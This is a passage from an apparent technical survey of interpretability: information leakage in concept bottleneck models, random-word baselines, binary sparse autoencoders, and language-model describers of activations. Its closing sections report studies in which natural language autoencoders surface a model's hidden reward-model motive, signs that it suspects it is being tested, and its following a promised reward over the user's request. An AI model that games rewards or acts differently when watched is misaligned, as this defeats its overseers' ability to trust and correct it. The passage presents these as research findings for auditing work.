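Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes useful information about the model's confidence, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. More is lost when concepts are missing from the list. When Parisini and colleagues kept only 22 of the 112 CUB attributes, the accuracy of a classifier given the true attribute values fell from 100% to 83.6%. A model that has to predict the attributes from photographs will usually do worse.

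Another remedy is to add unnamed scores, which are meant to carry the missing information so that the named scores encode only their own concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. They used the *AUC* to measure how well the named scores predicted a concept that was not on the list. The AUC is the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

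With only two named scores, the AUC for the missing concept was about 0.75. With an unnamed third score it fell to about 0.69, compared with 0.65 when the third concept was on the list, so the unnamed score seems to have removed some of the leakage. But the unnamed score's own AUC for the missing concept averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs. An AUC near 0 means that a score tracks a concept in reverse, so the average may include runs in which the unnamed score captured the concept. A user could not rely on the score to do this or know what it meant.

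Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training requires each score to contain information about its concept but does not exclude other information, so a score that contained the whole photograph would also meet the requirement. They therefore add a penalty for any other information. For a yes/no concept, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the score and its target, so all photographs of birds with black wings should get the same score for black wings. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which makes a small gap, such as that between 3.0 and 3.1, nearly useless to the classifier.

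The table compares a standard model with models that use this penalty at three strengths. Leakage here is the share of the uncertainty about unlisted factors that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts remove. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image datasets of simple objects. The model has to name the object's shape from concepts that give little information about shape.

| Penalty | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
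|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

Almudévar and colleagues say the lost accuracy should not count against the method, because it shows that the model relies less on unlisted information. This is reasonable if the goal is an honest explanation, but a model that is right only a quarter of the time is of little use for identifying shapes. Accuracy fell much less on CUB, where the concepts provide a lot of information about the species. There the high penalty reduced accuracy by about four points and concept accuracy by half a point, but almost two thirds of the measured leakage remained.

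The leakage figures also leave out information about the shape itself, because they cover only other unlisted factors, such as the colour of the floor. With the low penalty, the model still classified every shape in Shapes3D correctly, though the concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, so its scores must have carried information about the shape.

Correcting concept scores worked better in models with the penalty. On the datasets with informative concepts, correcting several scores in a standard model sometimes increased its error. Models with a low or medium penalty improved the most when users corrected only some of the concepts.

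### Sparse autoencoders with only zeros and ones

The amounts in a sparse autoencoder's code can hide information in the same way. An entry may have a clear meaning only when it is strongly active. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe an entry that responds to Python documentation in the top 70% of its range, but to all sorts of text below that. They removed the difference between strong and weak activity by replacing every positive amount with 1. The decoder then adds each concept vector at full length or not at all, so it can represent different strengths only by using different entries.

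Most of their tests used transcoders in the small language model SmolLM2-135M. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input through a sparse code. They measured interpretability much as Engels and colleagues did, by testing how well a language model's description of an entry predicted where that entry was active. Averaged over entries, the binary versions scored at least as well as the graded ones. One binary entry, for forms of the verb "search", got a perfect score.

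The binary codes had higher reconstruction error than the graded codes. When Quirke and colleagues replaced the originals with the reconstructions, the language model's next-word predictions also worsened more with binary codes than with graded ones.

The gain in interpretability also disappeared when entries were weighted by how often they were active, and the graded codes then scored slightly better. Some binary entries were active on more than half of all words and had no clear meaning, while no graded entry was active on more than 10%. The weighted score is closer to what someone would see when looking up the code for a word, because they are far more likely to find a common entry than a rare one.

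Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved the information from weak activations into these very common entries, though they did not test this directly. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some tradeoff of this kind. It proves that stricter limits on how much entries can mix concepts worsen the best achievable sparsity or reconstruction.

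One practical test used a few entries at a time to detect known concepts. After further training, binary codes beat graded codes on this test at three of the four layers tested, for example by 67.8 to 60.4 at one middle layer, but lost by 64.0 to 69.1 at the first layer.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. Models that use lists written by language models also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the answer depends on something not on the list, a model without leakage has to be less accurate, and user studies suggest that people value accuracy over interpretability. The model therefore needs some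 way to pass the missing information to the classifier.

Leakage is *benign*, on this account, if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must have a part that a correction changes and a remainder that it leaves alone. Let Y be the answer, X the input, C the true concepts and R all the remainders. *Sufficiency* requires that

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that, for someone who knows the concepts, the remainders say as much about the answer as the whole input does. *Localization* requires the part that a correction changes to be about as informative about the answer, given everything else in the representation, as the true concept is, given the other true concepts.

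In the "c₁ or c₂" example with only c₁ on the list, a separate unnamed score for c₂ would be a good remainder, because a user could correct c₁ without deleting c₂. The formal condition for localization is only a rough guide, though, because even with this ideal split, the changeable part carries 0.5 bits about the answer given c₂, while the true c₁ carries 0.31 bits when c₂ is unknown.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss that measures how well the model answers when all the concept scores are replaced with their true values. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency if corrections leave the remainders intact and the classifier is flexible enough. He has no proof for localization, but he expects it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected score is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

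His main test compared two models using 22 of the CUB attributes. One model trained with the new term and had 500 unnamed scores in addition to the 22 named ones. The other had only the named scores and learned to classify species from the true attributes, so little leakage could occur.

| | With 500 unnamed scores | Named scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| AUC for the named concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

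Corrections also improved the model with unnamed scores, and after enough corrections it did better than the other model with every attribute corrected. Without the new term, several leaky models gained nothing from corrections on this task. Espinosa Zarlenga found similar benefits from the term on four other datasets.

He also compared the five largest weights each model used to recognise a species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way. But the comparison doesn't show how much of each answer comes from the named concepts, because 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and a score with a wide range can have a large effect through a small weight.

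These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They give less support to the idea that leakage in the decimals of a single score is benign. A user who overwrites such a score also erases the leaked information, so the leakage can't be benign in this sense if the concept list is incomplete. For example, on one of the extra datasets, with only 9 of 85 animal attributes, a jointly trained model with a single number per concept was initially more accurate than the non-leaky model, but its accuracy dropped as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its scores.

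Successful corrections are also weaker evidence about what the scores mean than they seem. He trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, treating 22 of its neurons as concept scores in the new term. It responded well to corrections, although the neurons' average AUC for the concepts was only 0.81. Parisini and colleagues found that corrections can also mislead in *concept embedding models*, which compute one vector for "present" and one for "absent" for each concept and use a correction to select between them. If training includes random corrections, these always select the vector that matches the truth, so the model can learn to put more information about the answer into that vector. This happened on two of five datasets. A correction can then improve the answer by selecting the more informative vector, even if the concept itself contributes little.

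Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model explains its answers only partly, but says this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. That seems wrong for a hard model whose classifier uses only the named scores. Its answers may often be mistaken, but they follow entirely from those scores, and a user can trace each mistake. On at least 25.7% of all photographs, the model with 500 unnamed scores is right and the other model is wrong. For these photographs, the named attributes probably leave out much of what decided the answer.

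He also sets aside the safety objections, which he considers legitimate but not specific to concept models. Leaked information may include shortcuts, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and corrections may stop working when the inputs change. A model that used the scanner mark through an unnamed score could get every named concept right and respond well to corrections in tests at that hospital. A doctor checking the concept scores would see no sign of the problem until the hospital replaced the scanner.

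## When random words or the class name do the work

In the leaky models above, most scores still measured their named concepts, along with other information. Models can also classify well when the concept names are nonsense, so the scores measure no real concept. Their accuracy then comes from information in the activations that doesn't depend on the concept names, or from class names left in the prompts or training labels.

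### Random words and bird species

In 2023, Yan and colleagues replaced the attributes in their CUB experiments with strings of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 random strings, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's scores did as well as with 512 attributes written by GPT-3. Cutting the number to 256 made little difference, but with 64, the random strings fell far behind.

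They also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These phrases have more to do with birds than random words do. They did better than random words when there were few of them, but worse when there were many.

Yan and colleagues conjectured that CLIP turns random words into nearly perpendicular vectors. The version of CLIP they used represents an image as 512 numbers, so 512 perpendicular vectors would preserve everything in that representation.

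### Why enough random directions lose nothing

The vectors don't need to be perpendicular, as Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved. Suppose a classifier computes the score for a species directly from an activation z of d numbers, as w · z + b. A concept bottleneck replaces z with k concept scores. If each score is a dot product with a concept vector, and the concept vectors are the columns of a table V, the scores are s = Vᵀz. A linear classifier that gives these scores the weights a then computes

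a · s = a · (Vᵀz) = (Va) · z.

This is a linear classifier on the original activation, with weights Va. Va is the sum of the concept vectors weighted by a, so it can be any vector in their span. If k is at least d, random concept vectors span the whole space with probability 1, so some choice of a makes Va equal to w. The bottleneck then loses no information that a linear classifier could have used.

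For example, suppose two nonsense phrases have vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the classifier we want has weights (3, 1). Five times the first phrase's score minus twice the second's equals the classifier's score, because 5 × (1, 1) − 2 × (1, 2) = (3, 1).

With fewer concepts than dimensions, the best the classifier can do is match the projection of w onto the span. The remainder r = w − Va causes the error. After the constant term has absorbed the average, the mean squared error is the variance of r · z, which is at most λ‖r‖², where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. Since k random vectors capture k/d of a target's squared length on average, the expected error satisfies

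E(k) ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖².

For 512 dimensions, the factor 1 − k/d is 50% with 256 concepts and 87.5% with 64. The error reaches the bound only if the activations vary equally in all directions, and real activations don't. A classifier also doesn't have to reproduce every score exactly, as long as the right species still scores highest. Both facts help explain why 256 random strings did nearly as well as 512.

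The theorem is about random vectors, but the vectors for phrases about coloured wings are far from random. If the two phrases had the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), they would still span the plane, but reaching (3, 1) would take the weights 203 and −200. Training reaches such large weights slowly, and they greatly amplify any noise. This is consistent with the poor results from large sets of "wings" phrases. A long list of concepts therefore works best when its vectors are spread out, whether or not the concepts are relevant.

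### Limiting each class to a few concepts

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that we should compare models only when they use the same small number of concepts. Their measure, the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class. At an NEC of 5, the score for each species is a weighted sum of about five concept scores, few enough for a person to check. To reach a chosen NEC, they penalise weights during training and then delete the smallest ones.

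Showing a user only the top five concepts of an unrestricted model is not equivalent to training the model with a limit on concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species, only 0.12% of predictions changed in their own model, which was trained with the limit, while 98% changed in a model built with the method of Yan and colleagues.

That model, VLG-CBM, gets a list of visual features for each class from a language model and uses an object detector to find them in the training photographs. The table compares its accuracy at an NEC of 5 with that of a layer of random directions and that of Label-Free CBM, an earlier model that learns to imitate CLIP's similarity scores.

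| Dataset | Underlying network | Random directions | Label-Free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB | Trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In the last row, the random directions beat Label-Free CBM and come within eight points of the network without a bottleneck, which scores 76.70%. This network has already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so a few measurements of its activations in almost any direction can probably distinguish many of them. Training also selects which of the 512 random directions to use for each species, and there are almost 290 billion ways to choose five. The NEC limits how many concepts an explanation includes, but the choice of concepts and their weights can still encode a great deal of information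 about the species.

The limit can also be too strict. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with three classes and an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts, even if the images in each class vary widely. They propose counting concepts for each decision instead. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The *number of contributing concepts* (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts that supply at least 95% of the total contribution, averaged over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top three supply 96%, so the count for this decision is 3. If the threshold were 100%, the NCC would equal the NEC.

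De Santis and colleagues tested both limits on a model called M-CBM. To build it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary image classifier, had GPT-4.1 name the autoencoder's entries and label images for the named concepts, and then trained a concept bottleneck on those labels.

| Dataset | Without a bottleneck | M-CBM, NEC of 5 | M-CBM, NCC of 5 | Label-Free CBM, NCC of 5 |
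|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.67% | 72.54% | 73.70% | 58.08% |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 69.38% | 72.75% | 61.44% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 71.23% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

The choice of limit matters most for the skin lesions, which have only seven classes. There the model used 47 concepts under the NCC limit and 29 under the NEC limit.

### Training labels that reveal the class

Neither limit helps if the concept labels reveal the class. VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in photographs of the classes for which the language model suggested it. If the model suggested "yellow throat" for a single species, the training data mark it as absent from photographs of all other species, even those with yellow throats. Learning the concept is then almost the same as learning the species, and the concept works much like the earlier code that gave each species its own position in a list of 200 numbers.

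To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept with a phrase such as "bird pizza" but kept each concept's assignment to particular species. On CUB, the model used an average of only about 1.5 concepts per decision and came close to the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck. VLG-CBM's results in the first table are therefore weak evidence that its concepts match their names, even though it used only about five per class.

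They then had the detector look for every concept in every photograph. Accuracy fell with both real and random concepts, and the real ones did only slightly better at a low NCC. M-CBM's real concepts had a clearer advantage over random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but at about 10 or more the random words did about as well. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the NCC does not eliminate leakage.

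### Roman law and nonsense strings

Another approach is to change the architecture so that the classifier cannot undo the concept scores. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to many recent models' use of linear layers to compute both the concept scores and the answer. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the model's answers need not depend on what the concepts are.

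They demonstrated this with two lists of useless concepts. One came from the Wikipedia article on Roman law and included terms like "mancipatio" and "magistrate", along with ordinary words like "enjoy" and "normal". The other consisted of 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "qkfns". On ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, linear models exceeded 85% accuracy with either list.

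To remedy this, they compute the concept scores using two layers with a ReLU between them. (The paper's abstract places the nonlinearity after the concept scores, but the method description places it before them.) The two layers learn to predict how similar each image is to each concept according to SAIL, a model that compares images and text as CLIP does. The final classifier remains linear.

This change lowers accuracy even with relevant concepts, so Tapli and colleagues also use *distillation*, in which the final classifier learns to imitate a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. These are the results on ImageNet100 with relevant concepts:

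| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the activations | 91.30% |
| Linear concept model | 87.96% |
| Linear concept model with distillation | 90.37% |
| Nonlinear concept model | 82.27% |
| Nonlinear concept model with distillation | 85.56% |

Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings hardly changed the linear model's accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of the nonlinear model with distillation by about 25 points. The nonlinear model's accuracy therefore depends on the concept list, which is an improvement. But it still reaches about 60% accuracy with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

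A ReLU alone can't close the bypass. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a pair of hidden units can pass on any number unchanged, so a nonlinear encoder with enough units can do everything a linear one can. Whether it does depends on what it learns. Its training target has the same weakness as the linear models, because SAIL's similarities are dot products between image vectors and text vectors. If the encoder predicted them perfectly, and the strings' vectors spanned the space, a linear classifier could learn as much from its outputs as from SAIL's image vectors. The bypass would then run through SAIL's vectors instead of the original network's activations.

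The 25-point drop therefore suggests that the encoder's predicted scores are less useful for random strings than for real concepts. Perhaps SAIL gives nonsense strings such similar vectors that the differences between their scores are small and hard to learn. If so, a list of varied but irrelevant sentences might do much better than random letters. Distillation also undermines the remedy, because it rewards the classifier for recovering whatever information the direct classifier used. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models need further checks for leakage.

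They also propose a way to reject a bad concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts most similar to it, turn the similarities into probabilities, and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. With SAIL's similarities on ImageNet100, the average entropy is 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61.

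This measure works less well with other models. For CLIP on CUB, the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports averages of 4.456 for the bird attributes and 4.422 for Roman law. Lower is better, so by this measure the legal vocabulary would suit the bird photographs slightly better than the bird attributes.

### The class name in the prompt

Every model so far has had a trained classifier that could exploit the scores. CLIP can classify images without one, by comparing an image with a text for each class and picking the class whose text is most similar. In 2023, Menon and Vondrick had GPT-3 describe each class and gave CLIP prompts of the form "strawberry, which is red". They scored each class by averaging the image's similarity to all of the class's descriptions. Accuracy improved, and the answers seemed explainable, since one could see which descriptions fitted the image.

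Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and got about the same accuracy. The theorem about random directions can't explain this, because there is no trained layer to compensate for the random words. But every prompt still contained the class name. As a rough approximation, suppose a prompt's vector is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the description. The score for a class is then the image's similarity to the name plus its average similarity to the descriptions. With random words, the second part is about equal for every class, so the prediction depends mainly on the image's similarity to each name.

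In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the class name from the prompts. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. The last three rows are from their own method, which uses labelled images to determine each class's attributes.

| Text given to CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
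|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.3% | 31.6% |
| Class name and GPT-3 descriptions | 59.5% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3 descriptions only | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| Five attributes per class, from the GPT-3 descriptions | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| Five attributes per class, from a larger pool | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| No limit on attributes, from the larger pool | 45.5% | 19.4% |

Removing the name lowers performance by 44 points, while removing the descriptions lowers it by about four. The difference is large because the two give mostly the same information about the class, and the name gives it more reliably. Even the four points may have little to do with what the descriptions mean. Gare and colleagues attribute much of the gain from descriptions to averaging over several prompts, which can help regardless of which words are added.

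Still, 15.5% is 155 times the accuracy of guessing, so the descriptions carry some visual information. They don't carry more partly because GPT-3 wrote them from the class name without seeing any images. For example, it described strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless line drawings.

### What attributes chosen from images recover

To choose attributes from images, Gare and colleagues use CLIP to score how well each attribute, without a class name, matches labelled training images. They train a linear classifier on these scores and keep the five attributes with the largest weights for each class. They then discard the weights and assign each new image to the class whose five attributes it matches best on average.

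Choosing from GPT-3's descriptions this way raised accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4%. CLIP can therefore recognise some attributes without a class name, and GPT-3 had written some useful attributes but not assigned them to the classes where they helped most. Adding two large collections of visual attributes raised accuracy to 23.8%. These lists also did better than the original descriptions on ImageNet-Sketch and three other variants of ImageNet, although they were chosen without using images from those variants.

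Gare and colleagues' results without the limit suggest that vocabulary matters more than how attributes are selected, though they conclude that the selection method, not the vocabulary, makes attributes informative. With the same selection method and 16 labelled images per class, accuracy was 18.1% with GPT-3's descriptions and 45.5% with the larger collections, a difference of 27 points. Changing only the selection method raised accuracy by about four points.

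The comparison with GPT-3 is also uneven, because the selection method learns from labelled examples and GPT-3 had only the class names. Without the limit, the selection method's accuracy rose from 23.2% with one labelled image per class to 45.5% with 16. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors rose from 24.5% to 57.1% with the same numbers of images. Much of the information the attributes store about each class therefore comes from the labelled examples.

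Long lists can store a lot of information. In the version without a limit, giving every attribute on a class's list an equal vote scored 45.3%, almost as high as weighting the votes. If every class had the same list, equal votes would make all the classes tie, so the information must be in which attributes are on each list. A person can read five attributes and picture the class, but a list of hundreds works more like a set of trained weights.

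A classifier that adds up many attribute scores is also a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, so random strings might do as well as real attributes. Gare and colleagues include a comparison with random strings in a related experiment, which trained a linear classifier on up to 1,024 attribute scores per image, the same as the number of dimensions in this version of CLIP.

| Scores used | Accuracy on ImageNet |
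|---|---|
| Random strings | 65.4% |
| One collection of 634 visual attributes | 69.8% |
| Attributes from all sources | 71.1% |
| CLIP's image vector | 73.1% |

Random strings reach 92% of the accuracy of the best attributes. The remaining 5.7-point gap shows that word choice matters, but perhaps not because of the words' meaning. According to the theorem, 1,024 random directions would lose nothing, so the strings' lower accuracy suggests that their vectors overlap too much or that training didn't find the best weights. Real attributes may do better partly because their vectors are more varied.

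Even lists of five attributes, which leave much less room for this, may not show that meaning matters. The random directions of Srivastava and colleagues scored 18.0% on ImageNet with the same version of CLIP and about five directions per class. This is more than GPT-3's descriptions scored without the class name, but less than the 23.8% scored by the best lists of five attributes. The two tests differ because the random directions had trained weights and the attributes had equal votes. A fairer test would choose the best five random strings for each class in the same way as the attributes and measure how far accuracy falls below 23.8%.

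## When the writer or reader of a verbal explanation supplies the content

The class name works so well in a CLIP prompt because CLIP has already learned what a strawberry looks like. Prior knowledge also matters in some newer interpretability methods, which use one language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. A sentence can express far more than a fixed list of concepts. But the model that writes it and the model or person that reads it both know a great deal, so it is hard to tell how much of the content came from the activation.

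### What a message adds to what the reader knows

If a birdwatcher radios the word "crow" to a friend, the friend knows that the bird is black, has a stout beak and caws. The word picks out one of 200 species, which takes 7.64 bits, and the friend recalls the rest from memory.

Knowledge that the reader already has and uses is called *side information*. Let M be what the reader has to work out, X the message and S the side information. Then

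I(M; X, S) = I(M; S) + I(M; X | S).

The left side is everything the reader knows about M after getting the message. The first term on the right is what the reader would have known without it. The second is what the message adds, which cannot exceed the message's length in bits.

Suppose the 200 species live in 50 marshes, four to a marsh, and the friend knows which marsh the birdwatcher is in. Knowing the marsh gives the friend log₂ 50, or 5.64, bits, so the message needs only two binary digits to name the species. The friend can then always identify the species, which takes 7.64 bits, but only 2 of those bits come from the message. If we judged the message by the friend's success, we would credit it with almost four times the information it carries.

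The formula leaves out fixed knowledge, such as a field guide. If the friend owns a guide with 1,000 words on each species, the message "75" lets the friend look up all 1,000 words about the crow. The message still carries only 7.64 bits, because the formula measures uncertainty about which entry applies, not how long the entries are. To count the guide as well, we have to add its 200,000 words to the length of the message, so nearly all the content is in the guide, as it was in the lookup tables for groupings of birds.

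The writer can supply content too. A birdwatcher who sees only a black shape might report "a crow, probably looking for food". The part about food comes from general knowledge about crows. It may well be true, so confirming that the crow was looking for food would not tell us whether the birdwatcher saw it doing so.

### Describing activations without seeing them

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of activations reveal information encoded in the model under study (the *target*). The paper calls information privileged if we can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

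They studied two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes copies the activation for the last token of a text into another run of a language model, the *describer*, which then completes a phrase such as "The official currency of". LIT trains the describer to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations for the whole text. In the main tests, the describer and the target (the model that produced the activations) started as copies of the same model.

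Earlier papers had tested these methods on simple facts. For example, the target is given a text that mentions the United States, and the describer has to name the currency from the activations. Li and colleagues added a comparison in which the same model was given the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
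|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage over the text. LIT never sees the text, so it must still be using the activations to identify the country as the United States. But it can then supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, so the test doesn't show whether the target's activations also encoded the currency.

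To check that this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations. Given all the activations from one layer, it recovered the text almost word for word. They then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model, which matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact.

A describer from a different model family could help separate the describer's knowledge from the target's, because the two would differ. When Ministral described Llama's activations, however, LIT's average score fell from 0.64 to 0.08. The answers were still fluent, but one gave Japan as the origin of paella. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might fix this. In their tests, LIT worked only when the describer started as a copy of the target, which is also when it is hardest to tell which model's knowledge a description contains.

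### Facts that only one model has learned

Li and colleagues then made up 72 people, each with a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but did not train the describer on them. There were three versions of the facts:

- In the original version, the facts fit the names. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket.
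- In the shuffled version, Li and colleagues redistributed the facts, so that Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, even the names and countries are invented. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria.

The target read "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the describer had to name his country from the activations.

| Facts the target learned | Facts used for scoring | LIT score for country |
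|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | Original | 0.94 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.00 |

With the shuffled facts, the describer nearly always gave the country the name suggests instead of the one the target had learned. Li and colleagues conclude that describers often report their own knowledge.

This is probably right, but the scores may also be low because the activations didn't contain the country. The target could name 86% of the fantasy countries when asked directly, but it may not have retrieved the country yet while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna". In a related test with 200 fantasy people, a linear classifier trained on the activations found the right attribute only 18% to 38% of the time, from at most ten options. The target may also still associate the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan after learning that he is from France, in which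 case some of the 0.94 could come from the activations.

A reversed experiment avoids both problems by teaching the fantasy facts to the describer and not to the target. LIT still gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were few options, but any that weren't must have come from the describer, because the target had never encountered the facts.

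Other experiments show that describers can report information they did not already contain. Researchers at Anthropic trained describers called *activation oracles* on a model's activations, then applied them to copies of the model that had learned a secret in further training. In one test, the copy's outputs hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracles had not had this further training, so they could not have contained the secrets beforehand. They did at least as well as the best earlier method on three of four such tasks.

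Anthropic warns that an oracle may make inferences the target has not made. For example, the target may represent several details about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and the oracle may infer this from those details.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Training a describer to answer questions requires correct answers, and for most of what an activation contains, nobody has them. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem by training on reconstruction. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The writer, which they call the activation verbalizer, takes an activation h and produces a text z. The reader, or activation reconstructor, sees only the text and outputs a vector AR(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors,

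L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

after scaling all activations to length 1. The reader learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output closer to the original activation. The writer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce texts from which the reader can rebuild the activation accurately.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reader's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

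A text can lower this loss without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the texts became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They show snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask it which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The writer learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reader learns to predict the activation from that answer. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction, with a penalty that helps keep the texts readable, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs they evaluated.

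The FVE depends on both the text and what the reader has learned about activations. Comparing the reader's error with the error from always guessing the average activation corrects only for the reader having learned that average. A reader that has also learned what activations look like at the end of a recipe might reconstruct much of one from the word "recipe" alone.

### Evidence that the texts carry real content

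Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one text by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions of the text through the reader. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ, to the model's activation:

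h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have worked just by making that word more likely. A second test avoided this problem. The model's instructions said even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the text captured something the model was using, although the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's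 public service.

The NLA's texts also led the researchers to a fault in the training data, which they could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

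The results of the audit described earlier are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditing agents with an NLA found the model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to its training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. Since the writer started as a copy of the audited model, it could have mentioned reward-model bias from its own memory. The texts depended at least partly on the activations, though, because NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward-model bias in general. An auditor who wants to find out what a model knows may not care whether the answer came from the writer or the audited model, but the difference matters to anyone asking whether the model used that knowledge in a particular response.

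A similar doubt applies when NLAs suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations. But the writer might recognise the format of a benchmark and add that this is a test, even if the model suspects nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic never raised the rate and often lowered it. We would expect this if the texts track the model's suspicion, but more realistic prompts would also make a benchmark harder for the writer to recognise.

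### False claims and hidden codes

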